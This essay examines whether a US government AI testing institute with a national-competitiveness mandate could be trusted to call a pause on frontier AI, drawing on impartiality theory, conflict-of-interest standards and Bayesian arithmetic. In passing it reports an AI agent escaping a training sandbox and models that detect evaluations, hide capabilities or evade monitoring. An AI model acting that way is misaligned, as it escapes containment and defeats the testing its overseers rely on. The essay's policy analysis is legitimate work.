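# Can a government AI institute charged with national competitiveness be trusted to call a pause?

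## The US institute, its charges and what calling a pause would mean

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. It cannot order developers to do anything. But some proposals for slowing AI need a public body to say when developers must stop, and an office that already tests unreleased models is a natural candidate.

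Suppose that CAISI's staff test an unreleased American model and conclude that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that it can evade the people who supervise it. They could warn the company privately, but that would remove little of the danger if other companies were close to building the same thing. The staff would then have to decide whether to say publicly that everyone should stop. If only American companies obeyed, Chinese ones would gain ground. The staff also have written instructions to protect national security and secure American dominance of technical standards. A Chinese developer who heard the call to stop would therefore have reason to ask which purpose it served, as would an American who heard the office declare that no stop was necessary.

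### The parts of a pause call

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Outsiders learn about the dangers of these models largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a demanding kind of evaluation called a threat simulation. For a biological weapon, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the core steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference estimates how much the model adds to the danger.

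Someone still has to decide how large a difference would justify stopping, preferably before seeing the result. Some developers have published safety frameworks that specify worrying capabilities in advance and explain how test results affect whether they continue developing or release a model. Under such a framework, the company sets the threshold and also judges whether its own model has crossed it.

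A pause call takes that judgement out of the company's hands. It is a public declaration by an authorised body that frontier developers must stop a stated activity until a stated condition is met, and it can go wrong in any of its parts:

- who makes the call, and by what authority;
- what finding the call rests on, and whether anyone else can check it;
- which developers it binds, and what they must stop doing (a ban on releasing new models, for instance, leaves companies free to go on training them);
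- what ends it, such as a date, a repair or a test that the model passes.

It is easy to call a pause without specifying what would end it. The pause then lasts as long as the caller likes, which is a bad deal for a developer if the caller is its rival's government.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The company acted alone, without a pause call, and its decision did not bind anyone else.

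A call from Washington would reach further, but an American body could at most impose a domestic pause, which would bind American firms while foreign rivals carried on. A general pause would also have to bind foreign developers, who would stop only if their own governments made them or if they believed the warning. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in the cooperation this would require. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea of a joint venture with China, saying it would give away secrets. He also said he had kept his discussion of the technology with President Xi Jinping short to protect the American lead.

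### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under an arrangement that was voluntary from the start, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

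On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations" and said the new center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial systems secure. These reasons had little to do with safety in the older sense.

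The office's third name came from President Trump's renaming of AI. He said on 29 September 2026 that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* refers to a September executive order on the subject. By 30 September NIST had changed the heading of its general topic page on AI, which is now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). On 8 November the Associated Press called the office CAISSI and reported that it had used its old name "until recently". The office was therefore renamed between late September and early November 2026.

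The institute's leadership has been less stable than its place in the bureaucracy. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

### Six tasks, two charges

The current task list appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. In plain words, the institute is to:

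1. help write guidelines and voluntary standards for measuring and improving the security of AI systems;
2. make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
3. assess American and "adversary" systems, the uptake of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
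4. look for security holes and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control;
5. work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on tests and test methods;
6. represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

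Lutnick's 2025 statement contains the same six tasks in nearly the same words, so the autumn renaming did not change the institute's job. Apart from "SI" in place of "AI", the main difference is that general references to NIST and its staff have replaced mentions of one of its laboratories.

Most of the list amounts to a security charge, an official instruction to protect the country against threats, including those from rival states. The competitiveness charge, an official instruction to keep the home industry ahead of foreign rivals, is not stated in any single task. The evidence for it includes the demand for dominance in standards, the duty to shield American technology from foreign rules and Lutnick's promise to enhance American innovation. NIST has also said that it renegotiated the institute's testing agreements to reflect America's AI Action Plan, the 2025 White House strategy whose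 full title begins with "Winning the Race". Together, this is enough to treat the charge as real. An office with both charges has a dual mandate, meaning two official goals that can require opposite decisions.

The institute's sixth task is to resist "unnecessary" foreign restrictions on American technology. This could conflict with a general pause, which would need foreign governments to restrict AI development, including American systems. The institute could still support those restrictions if it judged them necessary to prevent a catastrophe. But the same office that has to promote American dominance would be making that judgment.

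The second task is narrower than it looks. Its examples of risk don't include a model that evades human control, although "such as" leaves the list open. The word "demonstrable" could also set a high bar, because a pause is often meant to address warning signs before anyone can show the harm itself.

### What the institute can do today

Its main asset is its access to developers' models. The institute made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model is able to do even where the public version might refuse. The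 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force the institute convenes.

So the institute could well learn of a danger before the public or rival companies do, but its options would be limited. The agreements provide for sharing information and for "voluntary product improvements". None of the six tasks lets the institute order a company to stop training a model or to withhold one from release. It could warn the developer, brief other agencies or speak out. Speaking out is risky because companies give access voluntarily and can presumably withdraw it. An institute that embarrassed its partners might see fewer models the following year.

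The institute is also poorly funded. The government allocates it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

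### Limits without a referee

Three events in late 2026 made it urgent to ask whether the institute can be trusted to call a pause, even though a body with so little authority might seem an odd one to look to for that.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left room for later laws.

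These steps run from the company to an auditor and back to the company's own board, whose directors would decide what to do if the auditor found something alarming. Trump promised outside oversight by a board of about ten people, which is also mentioned in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Yet by 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their word. Amodei said on the day itself that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

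Two months later OpenAI proposed something closer to a set of stopping points. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Brockman, its president, argued on 30 November that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

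They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which their chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model reads text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

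Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he also listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. These stem from the fact that companies train models in two stages. Loss measures only the first stage, pretraining on large amounts of text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

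A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's comparison of models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also objects that, under such a limit, companies could adjust their training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. They would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Alongside loss, he would track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

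The case against using loss as the only measure looks sound, but Kaplan's additions make checking harder. In Pachocki's scheme, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would adopt the common limits and hold itself to them. But if a company can make its figures look better by changing how it trains, somebody outside has to examine the training as well as the result. Testing whether a model evades monitoring requires access to the model itself, preferably before release. The outside examiner would need technical skill and access to secrets, and rival companies would have to accept its decisions even when those went against them.

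There is a good case that CAISI has the access it would need to call a pause, and a weaker case that it has the skill. The companies seem willing, at least in principle, to involve public bodies in such decisions. OpenAI's *our principles* says the company expects periods when it must work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI's September proposal for linked national and international rules, has a section headed "The United States should lead". OpenAI might be content to have an American institute referee those rules, but a Chinese laboratory would have to take the word of an office whose official tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and keeping American standards dominant.

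## What it means for such an institute to be neutral

Two companies could accuse the same institute of different kinds of bias, and either accusation could be true without the other. A small American developer might suspect that the institute goes easy on OpenAI. A Chinese developer might suspect that it judges all American companies more gently than Chinese ones, and not care how it treats American companies relative to one another.

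The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, in which people are impartial only in some respect and towards some group. Who in the group gains or loses has no influence on what they do in that respect. The encyclopedia's example is a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among the job candidates and among her own children, while caring far more for her children than for anyone else's.

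For a body that might call a pause, neutrality means deciding on the evidence of danger alone, whichever firm or country gains. There are four ways to fall short of that, so four senses need separate names:

- Neutrality between firms: the institute would make the same call on the same evidence if the model belonged to a different company in its own country.
- Neutrality between countries: it would make the same call if the developer were foreign.
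- Neutrality between outcomes: it does not favour "pause" or "carry on" before it sees the evidence.
- Neutrality in the search: it chooses which dangers to look for by how likely and how bad they are, regardless of whom the results might embarrass.

An institute can be neutral between outcomes and still treat a missed catastrophe as worse than a needless pause. For example, it might call a pause whenever it put the chance of serious harm above 5%. That threshold is low, but it could be right if the harm were large enough. The institute would be biased if it raised the threshold, or lowered its estimate of the risk to 4%, because a pause would hurt home industry.

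Bias in what testers choose to examine is harder to spot, because every individual result can be correct. If testers look for backdoors only in Chinese models, they will miss any in other models.

### Independence, competence and openness

Independence is freedom from control by anyone with a stake in the decision. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), on CAISSI staff reporting informally to the White House, mentions "independence concerns". On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the institute.

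Cancelling that move would make the institute more independent, but it would leave the six official tasks unchanged. Staff with no White House contact could still carry out an instruction to keep American standards dominant.

Neutrality is also separate from competence. The Stanford encyclopedia describes a father who has promised an heirloom to one of his two sons but flips a coin to decide which of them gets it. The coin toss is impartial, but it is the wrong way to decide. An institute that called pauses by coin toss would be neutral between firms, countries and outcomes, but useless.

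Neutrality is also separate from openness. Anyone can read CAISSI's tasks on a public web page, but that doesn't make the tasks less partial. Officials could also test a model in a classified setting and judge it fairly, though nobody outside could tell whether they had.

Existing criteria for judging AI oversight can fail to test for neutrality. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six oversight arrangements on legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct or halt a system, the ability of affected people to contest decisions, the level at which authority is held, and resilience. Legitimacy is the closest of these to neutrality because it requires public reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. A Chinese laboratory, for example, could reasonably reject "this keeps America ahead" as a reason to stop work. But an institute could meet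 this criterion without being neutral if it gave acceptable reasons in public and acted on others in private.

Being neutral also differs from being seen as neutral, and the Red Cross has long had to manage both. Under its principles, the movement takes no side in hostilities "in order to enjoy the confidence of all" (Solferino Academy, 2020). A separate principle of independence allows each national society to assist its own government but requires it to keep enough autonomy to follow the movement's principles. In his commentary for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Jean Pictet accepts that these societies need their governments' full support.

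The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not originally mean to send its own relief workers. According to the ICRC, the national Red Cross societies of countries at war asked it to, because people saw those societies as too close to the authorities. A society's nurses could have treated every wounded soldier alike, and the enemy would still have had grounds to doubt its neutrality.

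### A referee paid by the home team

If the home team pays the referee and he calls every foul fairly, should the visitors accept him? He is neutral between the teams but not independent of the home team.

Medicine has faced a similar question, because drug companies pay doctors and researchers whose judgement affects drug sales. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*).

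The US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work in its 2009 report. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the report's chapter on definitions, says a conflict requires only circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict therefore exists whether or not anyone gives in to the influence, and the referee has one even if he never makes a bad call.

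The committee anticipated and rejected the objection that people should judge him by his decisions. The people affected often can't judge the decisions, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage. Many decisions also have plausible reasons on each side, so people accept them only if they trust whoever made them. A decision to pause is even harder to judge, because if the institute stops a model and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the model would have caused one.

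The committee judges the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the decision-maker has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is greater when the primary interest matters more, the effects spread further and there is less accountability. By these criteria, CAISI would have a severe conflict in deciding whether to call a pause. Its competing interest is a national lead in a major industry, and NIST calls it that industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It would have wide discretion because there is no official threshold for a pause, and a wrong decision could affect people everywhere.

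The committee said that a charge of conflict of interest should rest on past experience and accessible information, and that suspicion among uninformed people is not enough. A Chinese developer could point to CAISI's published tasks as accessible information, but would also need to show that past experience supports the suspicion.

### The scientist who wants AI stopped

A scientist might have no employer, own no shares in any company, and have campaigned for years to end frontier AI. She would be independent, and neutral between firms and between countries. She might also be the most competent person available. But she would want one outcome before seeing the evidence on any particular model.

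The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell (2008) argue in *What Is Quality of Government?* that officials may support any cause in private life, but those strongly engaged in a cause should declare a conflict of interest and abstain from cases that could affect it. This rule would exclude someone who had spent years campaigning to build AI faster from deciding whether to call a pause.

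The rule seems too blunt if it excludes people who reached their view by studying the evidence. An engineer who thinks most old bridges are unsafe isn't prejudiced against bridges. It would be better to ask the scientist to say in advance what test result would lead her to let a model go ahead, and then see whether she accepts that result. An official who has never seen a danger serious enough to justify a pause should likewise have to say what result would lead him to call one.

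### Fair at home and hostile abroad

An institute that treated OpenAI and the smallest American start-up alike, and treated every Chinese developer as a threat, would be neutral between American firms but not between countries. Under Rothstein and Teorell's theory, it could still count as impartial if the law told it to treat Chinese developers differently, because they define impartiality as considering only what the law or policy specifies in advance.

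They define impartiality as a rule for officials carrying out policy, who must not consider anything about a person or case that the law or policy has not specified beforehand. An official who pays a benefit only to poor families with children is impartial, because legislators chose to help those families. She would be partial if she refused families of a certain ethnic group. The definition does not cover the choice of policy. They write that when a government weighs pensions against family support, there is "no such thing as an impartial way to decide".

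So if Washington orders an institute to treat Chinese systems as adversary systems, an official who obeys is impartial in Rothstein and Teorell's sense. The philosopher Brad Hooker, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise allows that people can apply a partial rule impartially, such as the rule that parents should look after their own children. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine look instead at the circumstances around a judgement. Both approaches would object to the paid referee, since Rothstein and Teorell also say that a civil servant who handles public contracts can't have a financial interest in any bidder. They differ when the policy itself is biased. Under Rothstein and Teorell's definition, an official can act on that bias and still be impartial, whereas the Institute of Medicine asks what the judgement is meant to protect and whether a competing interest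 puts that at risk.

Under the limit Rothstein and Teorell set, a state with "apartheid type" laws has bad government even if its officials apply them impartially, because such laws violate equal access to political power. This limit protects only people with a claim to take part in the country's politics, which a Chinese developer does not have in the United States.

In *Distant voices*, Fraser (2014) explains that the economist Amartya Sen used Adam Smith's figure of the impartial spectator to bring outsiders' views into moral deliberation and guard against parochialism. Fraser finds tensions in Sen's reading of Smith, but a general pause needs something like this broader impartiality because it would bind people who had no say in the institute's instructions.

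Some evidence suggests that procedural impartiality earns trust. *The Impact of Quality of Government as Impartiality* uses a poll of public administration scholars to rate institutions in 52 countries, and reports that impartiality affects trust in institutions. But this comparison between countries is weak evidence about whether people would trust a foreign state's officials.

Rothstein and Teorell object to experts deciding the content of policy, because this leaves little for voters and parties to decide. On that view, elected politicians would set the call threshold, which is how much danger justifies a pause, and the institute would apply it. This would leave the staff less room for bias, but American politicians would presumably set the threshold with American interests in mind.

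### A bias that never changes

A biased institute could still be useful if its bias were constant and known, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. If it were always reluctant, by the same known amount, to stop its own country's firms, it would fail neutrality between outcomes, but people could allow for that reluctance. They might take a call to pause very seriously because the institute had made it despite its bias.

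Correcting for an institute's bias requires the bias to be known and stable. CAISSI has had three names in about three years, and it lost two directors in 2026. A bias that shifts with each administration may be harder to correct for than a larger but constant one.

### When the bias is part of the job

Both parts of CAISSI's mandate are official duties, unlike the referee's pay, which is a private benefit. The Institute of Medicine's committee distinguishes a conflict of interest from a *conflict of obligation*, in which someone has two legitimate duties and can fulfil only one. Its example is a doctor who must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential and must also prevent the patient from infecting someone else, where neither duty clearly comes first. CAISSI's situation looks more like the doctor's than the referee's.

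For a pause call, a conflict between two official duties is worse than a conflict of interest, though it sounds more respectable. In a conflict of interest, everyone knows which interest should come first, so an official who puts the other first has done something wrong. But a CAISSI official who kept quiet about a danger to protect the American lead could say she was doing part of her job. She also couldn't easily recuse herself, because almost any decision about a frontier model affects competitiveness.

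Legislators could turn this into an ordinary conflict of interest by ranking evidence of danger first. The published tasks contain no such ranking. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article the day after Lutnick announced the new center, called the secretary's language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick had promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators.

### The charges, clause by clause

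None of the six tasks requires the institute to favor one American company over another, so the text poses little direct threat to neutrality between firms. Companies that share models and staff time with the institute may still get a more sympathetic hearing than those that don't. Neutrality in the other three senses is at greater risk.

The word "adversary" sorts AI systems by where they come from, which makes it harder for the institute to be neutral between countries and in what it looks for. The institute has to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but its task of looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" covers only adversary systems. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce added that the institute would work with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. A Chinese developer might reasonably fear losing access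 to chips after a bad test result.

The best defence of these tasks is that they fill a gap. American companies give the institute unreleased models under testing agreements, but it has no comparable arrangement with Chinese companies. Governments also have good reason to check foreign software for hidden access. In the same 2025 statement, the department referred to finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so it did not exempt American models altogether. But an insider could plant a backdoor in an American model too, and the specific instruction to look for backdoors does not cover American models.

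The phrase "demonstrable risks" requires evidence, which is reasonable to ask of a measurement agency. This requirement stops officials from halting an industry because of a fashionable fear. It could even protect Chinese companies, since an American institute that had to demonstrate a danger would find it harder to call a pause just to hold back a rival.

The clause strains neutrality between outcomes because it requires people who want a pause to demonstrate the risk, but doesn't require people who want to carry on to demonstrate safety. It also directs the search towards dangers that are easy to show in a test. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Models that hide what they can do are hard to catch by testing, but they are among the dangers for which people most want a pause.

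An institute charged with guarding against foreign regulation starts with a reason to prefer "carry on", at least abroad. But the clause covers only "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation, which makes it look like ordinary trade policy. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also aims to prevent unnecessary obstacles, as UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, explains. The agreement leaves governments free to protect health, national security and the environment.

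That is a fair defence of the wording. But the institute itself would judge what is necessary, and it has no matching duty to object when foreign rules are too weak.

The clause on "dominance" of international standards is the hardest to defend, though delegates to standards bodies do promote their own countries' proposals, and American tests might be chosen because they are the best available. If many countries used those tests, a call for a pause would at least rest on a shared measure. An institute that stopped trying to influence standards might see worse ones adopted.

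Those arguments support good standards, or American influence over them, but not dominance, which means that one country prevails whatever the quality of the tests. The US government has endorsed principles, adopted by World Trade Organization members, under which international standard-setting should not favour any particular country. The clause is therefore hard to reconcile with neutrality between countries, and it could also affect the search if staff promoted a test because it was American. A foreign laboratory would have reason to question the measure before seeing the result.

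### The argument against the institute

The argument that a partisan mandate makes a body unfit to call a pause has six premises. The relevant evidence follows each premise.

1. An institute is fit to call a pause only if the developers it would bind, and the public, have good reason to believe both its calls and its silences. Surveys of whom people trust bear on this, though they can't settle what counts as a good reason.
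2. Those people usually can't check the institute's judgement for themselves. This depends on what the institute publishes and what outsiders can reproduce.
3. An official charge to favour one side tends to bend close judgements towards that side. The history of regulators told to promote their own industries tests this, as do the institute's assessments of American and Chinese models.
4. The US institute has such a charge. The task list is the main evidence, and the halts that Washington sought in 2026 help to show how officials act when danger and competitiveness pull apart.
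5. People who know about the charge and can't check the judgement have no good reason to believe it. Probability theory can test the reasoning, and the reception of US cryptographic standards abroad offers a real case.
6. No practicable safeguard would give them a good reason. The proposed remedies test this.

If all six premises are true, the institute is unfit. Premise 5 looks the weakest as stated, because it ignores the direction of the bias. When an institute that wants American companies to win tells them to stop, its competitiveness mandate is little reason to disbelieve it. The mandate is a stronger reason for doubt when the institute stays silent, or when it calls for a pause that would also stop Chinese companies.

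Premise 1 also requires different things for different kinds of pause. A domestic-only pause doesn't require Chinese developers to believe anything, so an institute that favored one country over another might still be fit to call one. A general pause does require belief, either from those developers or from their government. The argument could therefore show that the institute is unfit to call a general pause without showing that it is unfit to call a domestic one.

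## When a biased institute would call a pause, and who should believe it

An institute charged with keeping the home industry ahead could be too slow to call a domestic-only pause, which reduces the country's lead, and too quick to call a general pause, which might preserve it. Some simple arithmetic shows how large these biases could be and how far a listener who knew about them should believe the institute.

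### How dangerous is dangerous enough

Suppose officials test an unreleased AI model and put the probability of serious harm at p. Let D be the harm that a pause would avoid if the danger is real. Any pause also has an ordinary cost, C, such as delayed medical research and idle data centres, and society pays it even if the alarm turns out to be false. The pause may cost the country part of its lead over rivals as well. Call that loss L, and let w be the weight that the institute's charge puts on it. The institute calls a pause when

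p·D > C + w·L

Dividing both sides by D gives the call threshold:

p* = (C + w·L) / D

An institute with w = 0 ignores the national lead, as neutrality between countries requires. At w = 1, it weighs a unit of lost lead the same as a unit of any other loss, and at w = 3, three times as much.

Suppose D = 1000, C = 50 and L = 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the quantities, and only their ratios matter. The threshold is 50/1000, or 5%, when w = 0. It rises to 15% when w = 1 and 35% when w = 3. An institute with w = 3 would stay silent about a model with a one-in-three chance of causing serious harm. Its officials could do so without lying or taking a bribe, just by following their instructions.

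The bias persists even when the stakes are higher. If D were ten times as large, the thresholds for w = 0 and w = 3 would fall to 0.5% and 3.5%. The gap in percentage points would be much smaller, but the biased institute's threshold would still be seven times the neutral one's, because that ratio is 1 + w·L/C, which doesn't depend on D.

Outsiders would struggle to detect the bias. Officials could announce a 5% threshold and quietly divide every estimate of p by three, which would have the same effect as honest estimates and a 15% threshold. Publishing the threshold therefore helps little unless someone can also check the estimates.

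CAISI's task list calls for dominance in standards but doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable in exchange, so in practice w would depend on what the officials' superiors praise and punish. Officials can also demonstrate a lead on a benchmark more easily than they can prove they prevented a disaster. If they are responsible for both competitiveness and safety, they may drift towards the goal they can measure, as regulators of older industries sometimes did.

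### Fear of the model and fear of the rival

The competitiveness charge affects only the term for the lost lead. The security charge can affect both sides of the calculation.

Officials who must protect the country from cyberattacks and biological weapons will take those harms especially seriously, which raises D. If D rises to 1500 while w stays at 1, the threshold falls from 15% to 10%. An institute with both charges could therefore be readier to call a pause than one that only promotes industry. This is a point in favour of giving the job to a security-minded body, but only for the dangers that body worries about. If its officials gave no extra weight to the danger of a model evading human control, their threshold for that danger would still be 15%.

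The security charge can also raise L. If rivals carry on during the pause, security officials may see the lost lead as a military loss as well as a commercial one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If officials agree and L rises from 100 to 250, the threshold is 20% even with D at 1500, which is higher than before security was considered. Whether the security charge makes officials quicker or slower to call a pause therefore depends on whether they mainly fear the model or the rival.

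Even a neutral institute could reasonably hesitate to call a domestic-only pause, because stopping American companies may only delay the harm if foreign ones would soon build the same dangerous model. If this halves D from 1000 to 500, a neutral institute's threshold rises to 10%, while an institute with w = 1 waits for 30%. The bias is therefore the gap between 10% and 30%, since a neutral institute would no longer act at 5% either.

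### Freezing a lead

A general pause also stops the rivals who were catching up. A country that expects its lead to shrink gains from this, so L becomes negative. With L = −40, w = 1 and the original values of C and D, the threshold is (50 − 40)/1000, or 1%. The institute would then call a worldwide pause over a risk that a neutral body would accept.

The result becomes absurd when w exceeds 1.25, because the threshold falls below zero and officials would gain by calling a general pause over a perfectly safe model. At w = 3, an institute that tolerated a one-in-three chance of disaster before stopping its own companies would need no evidence of danger to stop everyone.

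L is negative only if the leader expects to lose ground. A country pulling away from its rivals would lose by a general pause, and its officials would again be inclined to stay silent. Chinese commentators think the United States expects to lose ground. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article for China's state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. The article cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

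A duty to promote national competitiveness biases an American institute against calling a pause that would apply only in the United States, and towards calling one that would also apply to other countries when the American lead is shrinking.

### From a call to a belief

Most people will never see the institute's estimate of p. They will know only whether it called a pause, and they can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely danger is in either case. After a call, the rule is:

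P(danger | call) = P(call | danger) × P(danger) / P(call)

Here P(danger) is how likely the listener thought danger was before the call, and P(call | danger) is how often the institute calls a pause when a model is dangerous. P(call) is how often it calls a pause overall, including false alarms.

Imagine that three hypothetical institutes each judge the same 1,000 new models, 100 of which are dangerous. Before hearing from an institute, a listener should put the chance that any one model is dangerous at 10%. A neutral institute calls a pause for 90 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Half of its calls are right, so a listener who hears one should raise the estimate to 50%. An institute that favors industry needs much stronger evidence and makes only 49 calls, 40 of them right, so its call should raise the estimate to about 82%. An institute that wants to preserve a national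 lead by stopping foreign rivals makes 450 calls, 90 of them right, so its call should raise the estimate only to 20%.

| Institute | Calls when dangerous | Calls when safe | Danger after a call | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Industry-leaning | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |
| Lead-freezing | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

The institute that is worst at protecting the public makes the most believable calls for a pause. It misses 60 of the 100 dangerous models, but it so rarely stops a safe one that people should take a call from it very seriously. This does not make a more biased institute better, because most of the dangerous models would get through.

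Often the listener won't know which bias the institute has. Suppose a foreign developer thinks the industry-leaning and lead-freezing types equally likely. Lead-freezing institutes call pauses about nine times as often, so after a call the developer should think it about 90% likely that the institute is lead-freezing. The chance of danger is then only 26%, well below the 51% midpoint between the figures for a known industry-leaning institute (82%) and a known lead-freezing one (20%).

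A call for a pause could even make a rational listener less worried. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) discusses voters who like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. It describes circumstances in which a rational voter could react this way, though researchers sometimes attribute the reaction to motivated reasoning. The equivalent here would be an institute that targeted the best-selling foreign models. If it called pauses for 40% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, a call would lower the listener's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 7%.

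### Doubting silence and doubting calls

Whether this matters depends on what the listener would do with the information. Suppose a member of the public, like the neutral institute in the first example, would want a pause whenever the chance of danger was above 5%. At 10%, she already wants one. If a neutral institute stays silent, her estimate falls to 1.2% and she can stop wanting a pause, but if an industry-leaning institute stays silent, it falls only to 6.3%, so she should still want one.

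A Chinese developer with more to lose might stop only above 30%. He should stop if the call comes from a neutral institute or one known to lean towards industry, but not if it comes from one that wants to freeze its country's lead, or if he can't tell which of these two biases the institute has. The public therefore has most reason to doubt the institute's judgment when it doesn't call a pause, while foreign developers have most reason to doubt it when it calls one that binds them.

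A call to pause only American laboratories goes against the institute's mandate to promote national competitiveness. A Chinese laboratory that heard such a call should therefore worry about any similar model of its own, even as it gained time on its American competitors.

An institute may also stay silent about a dangerous model because it never tested it. If the neutral institute tested only half of all models, a model it stayed silent about would still have a 6% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as if the industry-leaning institute had tested everything and stayed silent. The neutral institute's calls for a pause would be as believable as before. A small budget can therefore reduce the value of silence as much as a large bias can.

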